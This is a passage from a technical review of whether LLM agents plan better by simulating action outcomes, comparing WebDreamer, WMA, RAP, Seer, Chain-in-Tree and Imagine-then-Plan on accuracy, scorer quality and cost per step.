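$$\Pr(s \mid h, a, \hat{o}) = \Pr(s \mid h, a)$$

Self-simulation can change a scorer's ratings only because the scorer makes imperfect use of what it already knows. Scorers often answer with a single word or digit, and they may overlook that the agent searched the same drawer eight steps ago. Writing a prediction gives the model more computation and puts such facts next to the action they concern. Self-simulation could therefore help even when the predictions are often wrong, and a note that takes less computation might help just as much.

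This argument doesn't apply to a world model trained on transitions from the environment, as in WMA or Dreamer-7B, because that training can give the model information about the site that the scorer lacks.

### The case for prediction

Gu and colleagues tested reranking on WebDreamer's 114 shopping tasks. Reranking did a little better than the reactive agent but much worse than full WebDreamer, and they concluded that simulation plays a crucial role. However, WebDreamer solved only eight more tasks than the reactive agent, so its lead over reranking was less than eight tasks. Even the eight-task difference has a 95% interval that includes zero (−3.8 to 17.9 percentage points).

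Chae and colleagues took the WMA agent apart on 200 WebArena tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the policy:

| Version | Shopping (50 tasks) | GitLab (50) | Map (100) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full WMA | 32% | 14% | 21% | 22.0% |
| Scorer sees no predicted outcome | 28% | 6% | 19% | 18.0% |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini as world model | 30% | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| World model trained to predict whole pages | 22% | 6% | 15% | 14.5% |

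Without the predictions, the agent completed eight fewer tasks, a difference that is again within sampling error (the interval is −3.8 to 11.8 points). With GPT-4o-mini as both the policy and the world model, the agent did no better than with no predictions, and only the world model trained on the sites improved its results. Predicting whole pages gave the worst result, which supports the decision to train on changes alone.

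Another WMA experiment suggests that the world model helps by supplying information the rest of the agent lacks. On new tasks from Mind2Web, the agent solved 23.7% with a 2-billion-parameter world model that read only the page's text, and 36.7% when the same world model also saw an image of the page. The policy, GPT-3.5-Turbo, couldn't see images, so the predictions gave the agent evidence it otherwise didn't have.

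The most direct evidence that correct predictions help comes from a test that used true outcomes. Chae and colleagues gave several models a page, a user's goal and ten candidate actions, one of which a human had taken. Without outcomes, the models picked the human's action 49% of the time on average. GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time without outcomes and 73% of the time when the prompt also showed the page that would follow each action. That difference is well outside sampling error for 100 cases. It shows that a scorer can make good use of correct outcomes, but the test didn't measure whether the outcomes a language model imagines are good enough to have the same effect.

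### Changing only the note

Without the simulation, the scorer loses both the predicted outcome and a piece of text about each action. Chen and Chen (2026) separated these two effects in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*. They kept a WebDreamer-style planner fixed and changed only the note that the scorer read beside each candidate action, using placebos for some of the notes, as in a drug trial.

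Chen and Chen graded 1,590 decisions in ALFWorld, a text version of the household. Its rules exist in a formal planning language, so a classical planner can compute the shortest way to finish the task from any state. A choice counted as correct if it left the fewest steps to finish. Each decision had four candidates: the planner's own action, two other legal actions, and one action that couldn't be executed then, such as taking a mug from a shelf the agent had left. A random choice would be right about 26% of the time.

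The scorer rated each candidate from 1 to 9. Rather than use the single most likely digit, Chen and Chen averaged the digits by the probability $p(r)$ that the model gave to each rating $r$, which avoids ties:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{r=1}^{9} r\, p(r)$$

They tested three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B with its thinking mode off, and Gemma-4-31B. The same model wrote the simulations and scored them. The first row gives accuracy without any note, and the others give the change in percentage points:

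| Note beside each candidate | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reranking) | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Generic text of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| What the action is meant to achieve | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Self-simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Self-simulations swapped between candidates | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True next observation | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
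| True observation, newly seen objects hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| True observation, success and failure reversed | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| True observations swapped between candidates | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |

Correct notes helped the scorers and misleading ones hurt them, so the scorers clearly used the notes. But self-simulation made no measurable difference to any of the three models.

In one of Llama's decisions, for example, a wrong simulation leads the agent to pick a useless move. The agent has to look at a CD under a desk lamp, and it has just seen a CD at the garbage can where it is standing. Without notes, Llama correctly rates taking the CD highest, at 7.34. It rates "Go to garbage can 1" at 6.82, although the agent is already there. Llama's simulation of that move describes the agent arriving and finding the CD, and the rating rises to 7.47, so the agent picks it. With the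 true observation, "Nothing happens", the rating falls to 5.04.

The placebos also mattered in a second version of the experiment, where the scorer saw all four candidates at once and named the best. Gemma's accuracy in this format was only 63.6% without notes. Self-simulation raised it to 69.2%, but meaningless text of the same length raised it to 70.3%, and a statement of intent raised it to 79.2%. Without the placebos, the 5.6-point gain from self-simulation would have looked like a benefit of imagining the future.

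### Whether the action works at all

Chen and Chen traced the missing gain to *executability*, which is whether an action has any effect in the current state. For all three models, a simulation that got this right for more of the candidates was more likely to lead to a correct choice. Naming the right objects hardly mattered. Simulations that were right about executability for all four candidates raised Llama's accuracy by 10.7 points, but a single error made the average effect negative for every model.

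Llama described 86% of failing actions as successful, including 95% of attempts to put down an object the agent wasn't holding. Qwen and Gemma made this mistake for only about a quarter of failing actions, but they gained nothing either, because their scorers had mostly avoided those actions already. Without notes, they chose an impossible action in less than 4% of decisions. Their simulations also tended to predict a failure correctly when the scorer had already ranked that action last.

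Notes from a better-informed model helped more than a model's own simulations, as expected if self-simulation fails because it repeats information the scorer already has. Qwen's simulations raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points and cut its impossible choices from 20.7% to 12.5%. They didn't help Gemma, which already had about as much information as Qwen. Llama's optimistic notes lowered the accuracy of both larger models by 2.5 to 3.3 points.

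When the real environment was used to correct only each simulation's prediction of whether the action could be executed, every model improved by 2.1 to 5.2 points. Asking the models to check an action's preconditions before simulating it was a poor substitute. All three models got better at spotting failures, but Llama began to predict failure for a quarter of the actions that would have worked.

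The gains from true observations in the table overstate what a better world model could achieve, because a true observation also reveals hidden state, such as what is inside a closed drawer. When Chen and Chen hid the newly seen objects but kept the effect of the action, Qwen and Gemma gained only about 2.5 points instead of 8. Most of the difference came from decisions where the best move was to look somewhere new. For these two models, a simulator that modeled the rules perfectly but had no information about where things were would have added little.

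### From one decision to a whole task

The picture changes over complete games. Chen and Chen ran the two larger models on 134 unfamiliar games, with up to 40 steps in each. At every step the agent sampled eight actions, kept up to four different ones and executed the one with the highest rating. Revisits are the share of moves that return to a place the agent has already been:

| Note | Qwen-27B: success | Steps | Revisits | Gemma-31B: success |
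|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 74.6% | 17.4 | 51% | 77.6% |
| None (reranking) | 81.3% | 17.3 | 39% | 70.9% |
| What the action is meant to achieve | 86.6% | 15.8 | 31% | 73.9% |
| What the agent last saw at that place | 87.3% | 14.7 | 29% | 72.4% |
| Self-simulation | 90.3% | 13.7 | 32% | 76.9% |
| Self-simulations swapped between candidates | 76.1% | 20.8 | 40% | not tested |
| True next observation | 88.8% | 12.7 | 35% | 77.6% |

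Compared with reranking, self-simulation added 9.0 points for Qwen and 6.0 for Gemma, and both intervals exclude zero. It did about as well as using the true next observation. For Gemma, though, the gain only offset the loss from reranking. The full planner solved 103 games, and the reactive agent solved 104.

Qwen's predictions of what was in each room were mostly wrong. When the agent went to an unvisited place because a simulation had predicted the target object would be there, the object was there 32% of the time. A note that listed what the agent had last seen at each place, without predicting anything, still recovered 6.0 points of the 9.0-point gain. Chen and Chen conclude that self-simulation works by restating the agent's memories and beliefs next to the action they are relevant to. The scorer doesn't need this restatement at a single early decision, but later it would otherwise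 have to search a long history for what each action implies.

In one game, Qwen had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it checked shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, then checked the shelves again and ran out of steps. With self-simulation, its simulation placed watches in an armchair and on a dresser. Qwen found no watch in the armchair and never tried the dresser, but it kept moving to new, plausible places and found a watch in a drawer. It finished the task in 16 steps.

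The prompts in this experiment included at most the last ten steps, which may explain part of the effect. An agent that had checked twelve shelves could no longer see what it had found on the first ones. A program that looks up the last visit to a shelf can restore that fact, so its note would give the scorer information it had lost, not just restate what was in the prompt.

Calling the simulations "restatement" also slightly understates what they do. An imagined target was there 32% of the time, but a first visit without notes revealed the target only 16% of the time. Guessing that a watch is more likely to be on a dresser than on a random shelf is a rough prediction. The evidence fits the view that rough guesses are enough in a household where a wasted step does little harm. Using true observations still took the fewest steps of any method.

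How far this result carries over to the web is uncertain. ALFWorld is deterministic, and the experiment deliberately included one impossible action among the candidates for every decision. A web agent chooses from elements on the page, so most of its clicks do something, and the choice depends on where they lead. Web pages also contain far more text than ALFWorld's lists of objects. All three models were fairly small and didn't reason at length before rating an action. A reasoning model might restate the relevant facts without a separate simulation step, which would shrink the gain further, but the experiment didn't test this. It also covered only one-step lookahead and ran each episode once. Chen and Chen suggest a web version of the test as a next step.

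### Errors that change the decision

A prediction can be mostly wrong and still useful if it is right about what separates the candidates. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured this in a grid world where they knew which parts of the state affected the decision. They gave the same planner 55 world models with different kinds of error. Total prediction error correlated only weakly with planning success (a rank correlation of −0.25, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), while error on the parts that affected the decision correlated much more strongly (−0.84). Two models whose total error differed by only 1% could have success rates of 97% and 37%. The parts that mattered also changed with the task, so the best model for one task could be the worst for another.

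The same idea can guide training. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) starts from points in WebArena recordings where different agents took different actions from the same page. A world model describes the result of one of these actions. A judge then reads the description, without seeing the action, and has to pick the page that really followed over a page that followed a different action:

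$$R_{\text{match}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judge picks the true next page} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose one click opens a forum post's comments and another opens the author's profile. The prediction "A new page loads with more information" fits both pages, so using it to pick the right one is no better than guessing. "The replies appear below the post" identifies the right page without the model having to describe the menus that appear on both.

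The dataset contains 7,730 decision points, some of them held out for testing. In the paper's tests, a separate model ranked actions better with the resulting predictions than with none, or with those from a world model trained in the usual way to reproduce the next page. The predictions also raised success on WebArena-Lite, a smaller set of tasks from the same sites. This is some of the better evidence that predicted content can help on the web. The world model behind these predictions was trained on those sites, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that self-simulation adds little to a single choice.

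Agents that learn by predicting may also improve for reasons other than predicting correctly. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict observations taken from the wrong transitions, and the agents kept much of the improvement in task performance.

### An exact simulator that agents use badly

If inaccurate predictions were the main obstacle, agents should plan better with an exact simulator. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a copy of the environment in which they could try an action without affecting the real one. The agents had to cross a frozen lake, navigate a house, move objects with a robot arm, or solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. At each step they could either simulate or act.

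| Model | Success without simulator | With simulator | Episodes with any simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | over 99% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

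Six of the nine models did worse with access to a perfect simulator. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, and by no more than two points. GPT-5's results changed more on individual tasks than on average. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but fell from 74% to 71% in navigation. The lake and Sokoban tests had only about 64 games each, so the 12-point rise on the lake amounts to about eight games.

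Qian and colleagues report that agents misused the simulated outcomes in about 15% of cases. Some kept simulating without acting. Others simulated only the action they already favoured, which could confirm a mistake but not reveal a better option. Episodes with more simulations succeeded less often, although this could be because agents simulated more on harder problems. Requiring the agent to simulate before every action made the results even worse.

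In a second group of tasks, the agents answered questions about images and could ask a video generator to show what a scene would look like after a change. GPT-5 never used the generator, most of the other models used it rarely, and accuracy hardly changed.

Some of the decline may also come from agents running out of steps. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, simulated and real actions count toward the same step limit, so an agent that uses half its steps in the copy has only half left for the task. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and the comparison left out Claude and Gemini.

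In the ALFWorld experiment, however, true outcomes improved the choices of much smaller models. The program simulated every candidate action and placed each outcome beside its action, so the models only had to give a rating. Qian's agents, by contrast, had to decide when to simulate, what to try and what to do with the result. One remedy that Qian's paper suggests is close to the propose–simulate–score loop.

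### How good does the scorer have to be?

A correct prediction doesn't help if the scorer ranks it badly. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate a scorer different planners need. A language model wrote database queries or short Python programs, and a scorer judged whether they were correct. The simplest planner, reranking, sampled several complete programs and returned the highest-scoring one. Tree search built programs one piece at a time and used the scorer to decide which partial program to extend.

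To control the scorer's accuracy, Chen and colleagues started with a scorer that had access to the correct answer. It returned the correct score $s$ with a chosen probability $\tau$ and the reversed score $1 - s$ otherwise. Tree search did worse than reranking when $\tau$ was 0.8 or less, and did better only at about 0.9. When a bad first piece gets a high score, tree search keeps extending it and rarely recovers, whereas reranking chooses only once, at the end.

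Real scorers from that time mostly fell short. The table gives the share of pairs in which the scorer preferred a correct program to a wrong one. Spider and Bird are sets of database questions, and the arrows show the improvement when the scorer could also see whether the program ran and what it returned:

| Scorer | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% → 83.6% | 49.4% → 79.6% | 62.2% → 70.6% |
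| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% → 90.0% | 64.3% → 89.2% | 72.1% → 76.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

Whether a program can run matters here too. In half of a sample of CodeLlama's errors on Bird, the model had chosen a query that couldn't run. Running each program and rejecting those that failed accounted for most of the improvement on the database questions.

Reaching the 90% threshold did not guarantee that tree search would beat reranking. On Spider, GPT-3.5-Turbo with execution results reached it, yet tree search answered 66.0% of the questions correctly and reranking answered 67.0%. Only the scorer with access to the correct answer produced statistically significant gains over reranking. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones are likely to be more accurate scorers. The 90% threshold is specific to these tasks and this form of tree search, but it helps explain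 why deeper planning with a language model so often disappoints.

*Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the scorer's contribution from the world model's. Its agents answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages, with help from two separate models. A simulator, trained on 700,000 real tool calls, predicts what a search or page visit will return. A scorer, which the paper calls an estimator, is trained on a million points in real attempts to predict whether the attempt will end in a correct answer. At each step the agent proposes several actions, and Seer picks one based on the simulated responses.

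They tested eight agent models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, with up to four candidates per step. These are the averages across the eight:

| How the agent chose | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No comparison of candidates | 41.9% |
| Direct scoring, no predicted responses | 47.8% |
| Trained scorer, simulated responses (Seer) | 50.6% |
| Prompted scorer, real responses | 48.7% |
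| Trained scorer, real responses | 53.9% |

Seer gained 8.7 points over the plain agent, 5.9 from direct scoring and 2.8 from the simulated responses. Real responses would have added another 3.3 points but would have required executing every candidate. On average, a trained scorer with simulated responses did slightly better than a prompted scorer with real ones, so improving the scorer helped at least as much here as making the predictions perfect.

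The 2.8-point advantage is modest but consistent. Seer beat direct scoring with seven of the eight agents, by at most six questions each time, and tied with the other. Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage to what an action can reveal, such as the page behind a search result. That explanation needs care, because the simulator receives only the tool call, not the page, and has to rely on what it learned about typical responses. Direct scoring may also have been held back because the scorer was trained on histories that contained tool responses, which makes an action without one an unfamiliar input. Scoring each action with a placebo response would have tested this.

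Self-simulation did no better in this setting than in single ALFWorld decisions. Zhou and colleagues adapted RAP so that the agent's own model predicted and rated the outcomes. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 8.3% to 8.0% with a 4-billion-parameter agent and from 14.2% to 13.9% with a 9-billion-parameter one. Seer, which also used four candidates, reached 18.8% and 25.2% respectively.

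A longer list of candidates is more likely to include a good action but gives the scorer more chances to be fooled. If a scorer prefers the best action to each rival with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the best of $k$ candidates wins with probability

$$p^{\,k-1}$$

For $p = 0.9$, this is 73% with four candidates and 4% with 32. Real errors are not independent and several actions may be equally good, so the actual decline is less steep. With Seer, the smallest Qwen agent improved on GAIA from 29.1% with four candidates to 41.7% with 32, while the largest fell from 76.7% to 72.8%. Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the correct answers and had it choose among the largest agent's candidates. Its choice matched that of Seer's scorer 25.0% of the time with four candidates, which is about chance, and 10.0% of the time with 32.

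## What does simulation cost in calls, time and money?

A reactive agent calls its language model once per step. To count the calls in the propose–simulate–score loop, write $k$ for the number of candidate actions, $m$ for the simulated futures per candidate, $r$ for the ratings per future and $H$ for the planning horizon. Each future needs $H$ predictions, with $H-1$ imagined actions between them, because the candidate itself is the first action. WebDreamer also needs one call to propose candidates and one to filter them, so each executed step takes

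$$\text{calls} = 2 + k\,m\,\big[H + (H-1) + r\big]$$

As an illustration, take three candidates that survive the filter, three simulated futures for each, and one rating per future:

| Calls per executed step | $H = 1$ | $H = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing and filtering | 2 | 2 |
| Predictions | 9 | 27 |
| Imagined later actions | 0 | 18 |
| Ratings | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 56 |

A shopping task of four or five steps would take about 90 calls at the short horizon and 250 at the long one. The count grows only in proportion to $H$ because WebDreamer simulates a single next action on each predicted page. If it simulated three actions on every page, a horizon of three would need 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 predictions, even with one sample of each.

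The nine futures don't depend on each other, so they can be simulated at the same time. The user then waits only for the longest chain of dependent calls, which is $2H + 2$ calls at a horizon of $H$, or four at a horizon of one and eight at a horizon of three. Running calls in parallel doesn't save money, because the agent's owner still pays for every call.

### One iteration of RAP

RAP's count depends on the problem. On GSM8K, suppose the search proposes $d$ sub-questions at each step, rates each of them, and samples $n$ answers to the chosen one to measure its confidence. During the rollout of $R$ further steps, it skips the confidence measure and answers each chosen sub-question once:

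$$\text{calls} = (2d + n) + R\,(2d + 1)$$

This assumes that the program predicts a state only for the child it visits. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) describes RAP's implementation this way. With $d = 3$, $n = 3$ and three rollout steps, the first iteration takes 9 + 21 = 30 calls, 12 of them proposals.

Ten iterations like that would make 120 proposals, but Li measured only 46 per problem on GSM8K with LLaMA3-8B, three branches and ten iterations. Later iterations often pass through parts of the tree that already exist, or reach an answer early. Calls also differ greatly in how much computation they need. A self-evaluation requires only the probability of "Yes", while answering a sub-question requires writing out the arithmetic. In Li's runs, proposals took an eighth of the total running time, and answering and rating took most of the rest.

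### Minutes and dollars on websites

Gu and colleagues timed three kinds of agent on VisualWebArena, all with GPT-4o. These are averages per task:

| Site | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Tree search with real interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified ads | 68 s, 3.4 steps | 184 s, 4.1 steps | 749 s, 9.9 steps |
| Reddit copy | 84 s, 5.1 steps | 234 s, 5.2 steps | 972 s, 13.6 steps |
| Shop | 88 s, 4.5 steps | 179 s, 4.5 steps | 786 s, 11.4 steps |

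WebDreamer took 2 to 2.8 times as long as the reactive agent, and tree search took about four times as long as WebDreamer. Gu and colleagues call the overhead of simulation minimal, which is fair compared with tree search, but a shopper would notice waiting three minutes instead of one and a half.

WebDreamer averaged 40 to 45 seconds per step, and the reactive agent averaged 16 to 20. Simulation added 20 to 29 seconds to each step, much less than one might expect from the number of extra calls. Gu and colleagues expect that running more of the calls in parallel would reduce this further.

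Tree search can improve less in this way because, to try a second option on the fifth page, it has to reset the site and repeat the four clicks that led there, in order.

WebDreamer cost about $1 per task in API fees at 2024 prices. Its success rate on VisualWebArena was six percentage points higher than the reactive agent's, or one extra task solved in every 17, so each extra success cost up to $17. Subtracting the reactive agent's fees makes this figure somewhat lower.

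Chae and colleagues report a similar advantage over tree search for the WMA agent on WebArena. WMA averaged 140 seconds per task, against 748 for tree search, mostly because simulation avoids clicks and resets. Its API bill was also 6.8 times smaller, but that figure doesn't measure what simulation saves. Chae and colleagues attribute the difference to the images that the tree-search agent sends to GPT-4o, while WMA reads pages as text, so a text-only tree search would presumably have been much cheaper too. The bill also probably leaves out WMA's world model and scorer, which are 8-billion-parameter models that the researchers ran themselves.

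### The same budget spent differently

A planner that makes twenty calls per step should beat an agent that makes one. Anyone choosing between them needs to know whether the same budget would help as much if it went to more samples, longer reasoning or a better model.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 the same prompt repeatedly until an external program confirmed that an answer was correct. This kept most of the gains of more elaborate systems that fed criticism back to the model. On the Game of 24, 150 such queries reportedly solved 70% of the problems, compared with 74% for Tree of Thoughts. When GPT-4 checked its own answers instead, results got worse in almost every domain, largely because it rejected correct solutions.

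Repeated sampling has limits of its own. In the Tree of Thoughts experiments, a single chain of thought solved 4% of the games. If all games were equally hard and attempts were independent, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.96^{100} \approx 98\%$$

The measured figure was 49%. Some games must be so hard for the model that more attempts hardly help, and a search that builds on partial progress helps more with those. Sampling also needs a reliable way to check answers. Arithmetic can check them in the Game of 24, but the agent can't rely on a shopping site to confirm that it has found the right kettle, and it can't simply try again after a wrong purchase.

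RAP's narrow lead on GSM8K over a vote among ten chains of thought seems less impressive given its running time. In Li's tests with LLaMA3-8B, RAP took 5.5 hours on 100 problems and solved 61, while one chain of thought per problem took 0.57 hours and solved 32. At that rate, ten chains per problem would take roughly as long as RAP. Li didn't test a vote among ten chains, but voting raised LLaMA-33B's accuracy from 29.4% to 46.8% in an experiment by Hao and colleagues, so it could probably close much of the 29-point gap between RAP and a single chain.

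Li also reports API costs for ten Blocksworld problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. RAP solved five for $8.86, and a simple reactive agent solved two for $0.55. The reactive agent could have attempted each problem 16 times for the price of RAP, with a short program checking which plans work. Whether 16 attempts would have matched RAP is unknown, and ten problems are too few to say much about either method.

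The WMA experiment on websites compares methods on more equal budgets than the paper's emphasis suggests. At each step, WMA samples 20 actions from its policy, simulates the three most frequent and rates the outcomes. The chain-of-thought baseline also samples 20 actions, but takes the most frequent one without simulating it. With GPT-4o-mini, the baseline solved 9.4% of WebArena's tasks and WMA solved 13.5%. WMA's simulations and ratings added only six calls per step, all to small models. This comparison leaves out the cost of training those models, and only WMA had a world model, which was trained on WebArena's own sites.

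WebDreamer lacks even this control. Its reranking test removed the simulation without spending the saved calls on anything else.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, ran a more deliberate comparison with Qwen3-8B on 140 ALFWorld tasks. They gave several methods without a world model a similar budget to their own:

| Use of the budget | Agent without extra training | Trained agent |
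|---|---|---|
| Refining its own proposed action | 22.6% | 68.9% |
| Making several attempts | 20.5% | 59.7% |
| Choosing among several actions | 36.4% | 78.1% |
| Imagine-then-Plan | 41.4% | 88.6% |

Without extra training, agents that imagined the future completed seven more tasks than agents that only chose among actions, with a 95% interval of −6.4 to 16.4 points. For the trained agents, the interval is 1.8 to 19.1 points, so that lead is unlikely to be luck. But much of the lead depends on a final round of reinforcement learning. Without it, Liu and colleagues' agent fell to 71.4%, below the trained agent that only chose among actions. In both columns, the world model had also learned from ALFWorld transitions. The test matches what the agents use while acting, but not what they had learned beforehand.

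Choosing among several actions also beat RAP, which solved 28.6% of the same tasks. A planner can easily spend a large budget badly.

The simplest alternative to simulation is a stronger model. The plain web agent SeeAct gained about as much on Online-Mind2Web from a move to GPT-5 as WebDreamer gained from simulation. If the simulation loop makes 20 calls of similar length at each step, replacing them with one call to a model up to 20 times as expensive would cost no more. Longer reasoning is harder to price because one call can use thousands of tokens, so a fair comparison should count tokens, not calls.

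A developer who uses simulation has to choose between more candidates and more depth. Chae and colleagues tested this with a hybrid that simulated alternatives at each page but used real clicks to go deeper. With three candidates and a depth of one, the agent solved 17.1% of tasks. Tripling the depth raised this to 19.6%, and tripling the number of candidates instead raised it to 20.5%. Depth helped less partly because the identifiers of page elements could change when a page reloaded, so a sequence of actions that worked during the search might fail when the agent executed it.

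### Branching only where the choice is open

Many steps don't require comparing alternatives. In a word problem where James writes 12 pages a week and the goal is to find his yearly total, the next step is to multiply by 52, and exploring three versions of that step wastes most of the effort.

Chain-in-Tree adds a check before the search branches. In the version that Li recommends, the policy proposes one step and a language model rates how unavoidable that step is on a scale from 1 to 4. If the rating is high enough, the program takes the step. Otherwise, it generates the usual set of alternatives. With RAP, Chain-in-Tree also stops taking single steps if the world model has low confidence in the predicted state.

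Let $E$ be the number of nodes that the search expands, $E_c$ the number it judges routine, $k$ the usual number of branches and $k_c$ the number of proposals needed for a routine node. The number of proposals falls from $kE$ to

$$k\,(E - E_c) + k_c\,E_c$$

If 15 of 20 nodes are routine, with $k = 3$ and $k_c = 1$, the total falls from 60 to 30. The formula covers only proposals, and the checks also take calls, although their answers are short.

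Li tested this on 100 problems each from GSM8K and Math500, a set of harder mathematics problems. Each cell shows the total hours and the number of problems solved:

| Search, model and problems | Chain of thought | Full search | With Chain-in-Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP, LLaMA3-8B, GSM8K | 0.57 h, 32 | 5.53 h, 61 | 1.25 h, 57 |
| RAP, LLaMA3-8B, Math500 | 0.57 h, 17 | 8.03 h, 18 | 3.15 h, 26 |
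| Tree of Thoughts, Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 0.96 h, 96 | 2.25 h, 98 | 0.51 h, 97 |
| Tree of Thoughts, Qwen3-32B, Math500 | 1.61 h, 79 | 20.96 h, 87 | 4.57 h, 86 |

Only RAP has a separate world model, but the savings were large for both kinds of search. The paper's headline figure is a 75–85% reduction in running time, but the reduction ranged from 40% to 82% across all 14 combinations of model, search method and problem set. In the RAP runs, LLaMA3-8B had some help from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, which judged which steps were routine. In some cases, there was little to gain from search. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B solved 96 problems with plain chain of thought and 98 with the full search.

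Another version of Chain-in-Tree samples several steps and skips branching if at least half of them agree. This version is less dependable, and one implementation made more policy calls than the full search in 4 of the 14 combinations because a few problems produced extremely long chains. On the ten Blocksworld problems, it cut RAP's cost from $8.86 to $1.67 but solved only two, the same as the reactive agent. Claude kept proposing the same move, so the program rarely explored another. The recommended version solved four but cost $6.97.

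### Choosing how far to look

Chain-in-Tree reduces the breadth of the search, while Imagine-then-Plan reduces its depth. Before each real action, the agent chooses how many steps $K$ to simulate, which can be zero. The agent and its world model then simulate a single future of $K$ steps, which the agent reads before acting. This takes roughly $2K + 2$ calls, or 8 when $K = 3$, compared with 56 in the earlier example. However, with only one simulated future, the agent can't compare candidate actions side by side.

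The version without agent training simply asks the model how far to look. The trained version learns from expert recordings. For each recorded action $a^*$ in state $s$, the program tries imagined futures $\hat\tau^{(k)}$ of different lengths and picks the one that best helps the agent predict what the expert did, minus a charge for length:

$$\tilde K = \arg\max_k \left[\log p(a^* \mid s, \hat\tau^{(k)}) - \lambda k\right]$$

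Suppose the log probability is −1.5 with no imagined steps, −0.9 with one and −0.8 with two. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$ per imagined step, the scores are −1.5, −1.1 and −1.2. One step is best, because the second raises the log probability by only 0.1, less than its penalty. Reinforcement learning then refines the choice, again with a penalty for each imagined step.

Liu and colleagues measure token use on a scale where 0 is an agent that never simulates actions and 1 is an agent that always looks ahead the maximum distance, which is five steps in ALFWorld. Their method scored 0.25 without agent training and 0.21 with it, avoiding 75% and 79% of the extra tokens. RAP scored 0.42. When agents always looked ahead a fixed number of steps, success peaked at three and fell beyond that as prediction errors built up.

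Simulation was still slow. The trained agent took a median of 14.2 seconds per decision on A100 GPUs, and imagination took a median of 7.8 seconds. One decision in twenty took more than 31.8 seconds.

### Smaller simulators

A developer can also make each call cheaper by using a smaller model. Dreamer-7B is much smaller than GPT-4o but came close to its results as WebDreamer's world model. Small models can handle scoring too. When Chae and colleagues replaced WMA's trained 8-billion-parameter scorer with a prompted GPT-4o-mini, success fell only from 13.5% to 12.7%.

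The format of the prediction matters for the same reason. A WebArena page is about 4,000 tokens long, so predicting nine whole pages would mean writing about 36,000 tokens before the agent's first click. Short descriptions of the changes avoid nearly all of that.

These savings first require collecting data and training a model. Chae and colleagues needed only about three GPU-hours for training, but collecting the data took 4,350 runs, more than five times the number of tasks in WebArena. Liu and colleagues' figures for ALFWorld add up to a little over 60 GPU-hours for collecting attempts and training both the world model and the agent. A company whose agent visits the same few sites every day could recover such costs quickly. For a single task on an unfamiliar site, prompting a general model to simulate is cheaper than training one, and acting without simulation is the cheapest option.

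## When is an explicit simulator better than a language model?

A planner can get its transitions from an explicit simulator instead of a language model. A copy of a shop's website returns the shop's real search results, and a program that encodes a game's rules applies them the same way on every move. But someone has to build the simulator, and an outsider can't do that for most websites.

The table compares four sources of transitions. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard notation for states, actions and goals that general-purpose planning programs can read.

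| Source | Coverage | Correctness | Cost per query | Cost to build | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resettable copy of the environment | Software that someone can copy and host | Exact, while the copy matches the original | A real action, plus a reset and replay to go back | High, because it needs the software and its data | Mistakes stay inside the copy |
| PDDL model with a classical planner | Tasks with rules that someone can state fully | Plans are right if the model is right | Tiny | Usually an expert's time | Planning touches nothing, but a missing rule can hide a danger |
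| Program written by a language model | Rules that the model can work out from text or recordings | Consistent, so a bug recurs every time | Tiny | A few model calls, plus testing | As for PDDL |
| Direct prediction by a language model | Almost anything that text can describe | Varies, and is worst for hidden data | At least one model call | Nothing for prompting, more for training | Simulating touches nothing, but a wrong prediction can approve a harmful action |

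### Searching the real site

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes the tree search with real interactions that earlier sections compared with WebDreamer. It is a *best-first search*, which keeps a list of pages it could continue from and always picks the one with the highest score. GPT-4o scores pages on WebDreamer's scale of 1, 0.5 and 0, but it rates real pages rather than simulated ones. GPT-4o also proposes up to five actions on the chosen page, and the program executes each one on the test site and adds the resulting pages to the list. After exploring at most 20 pages, up to five actions deep, the agent goes to the highest-scoring page it has found.

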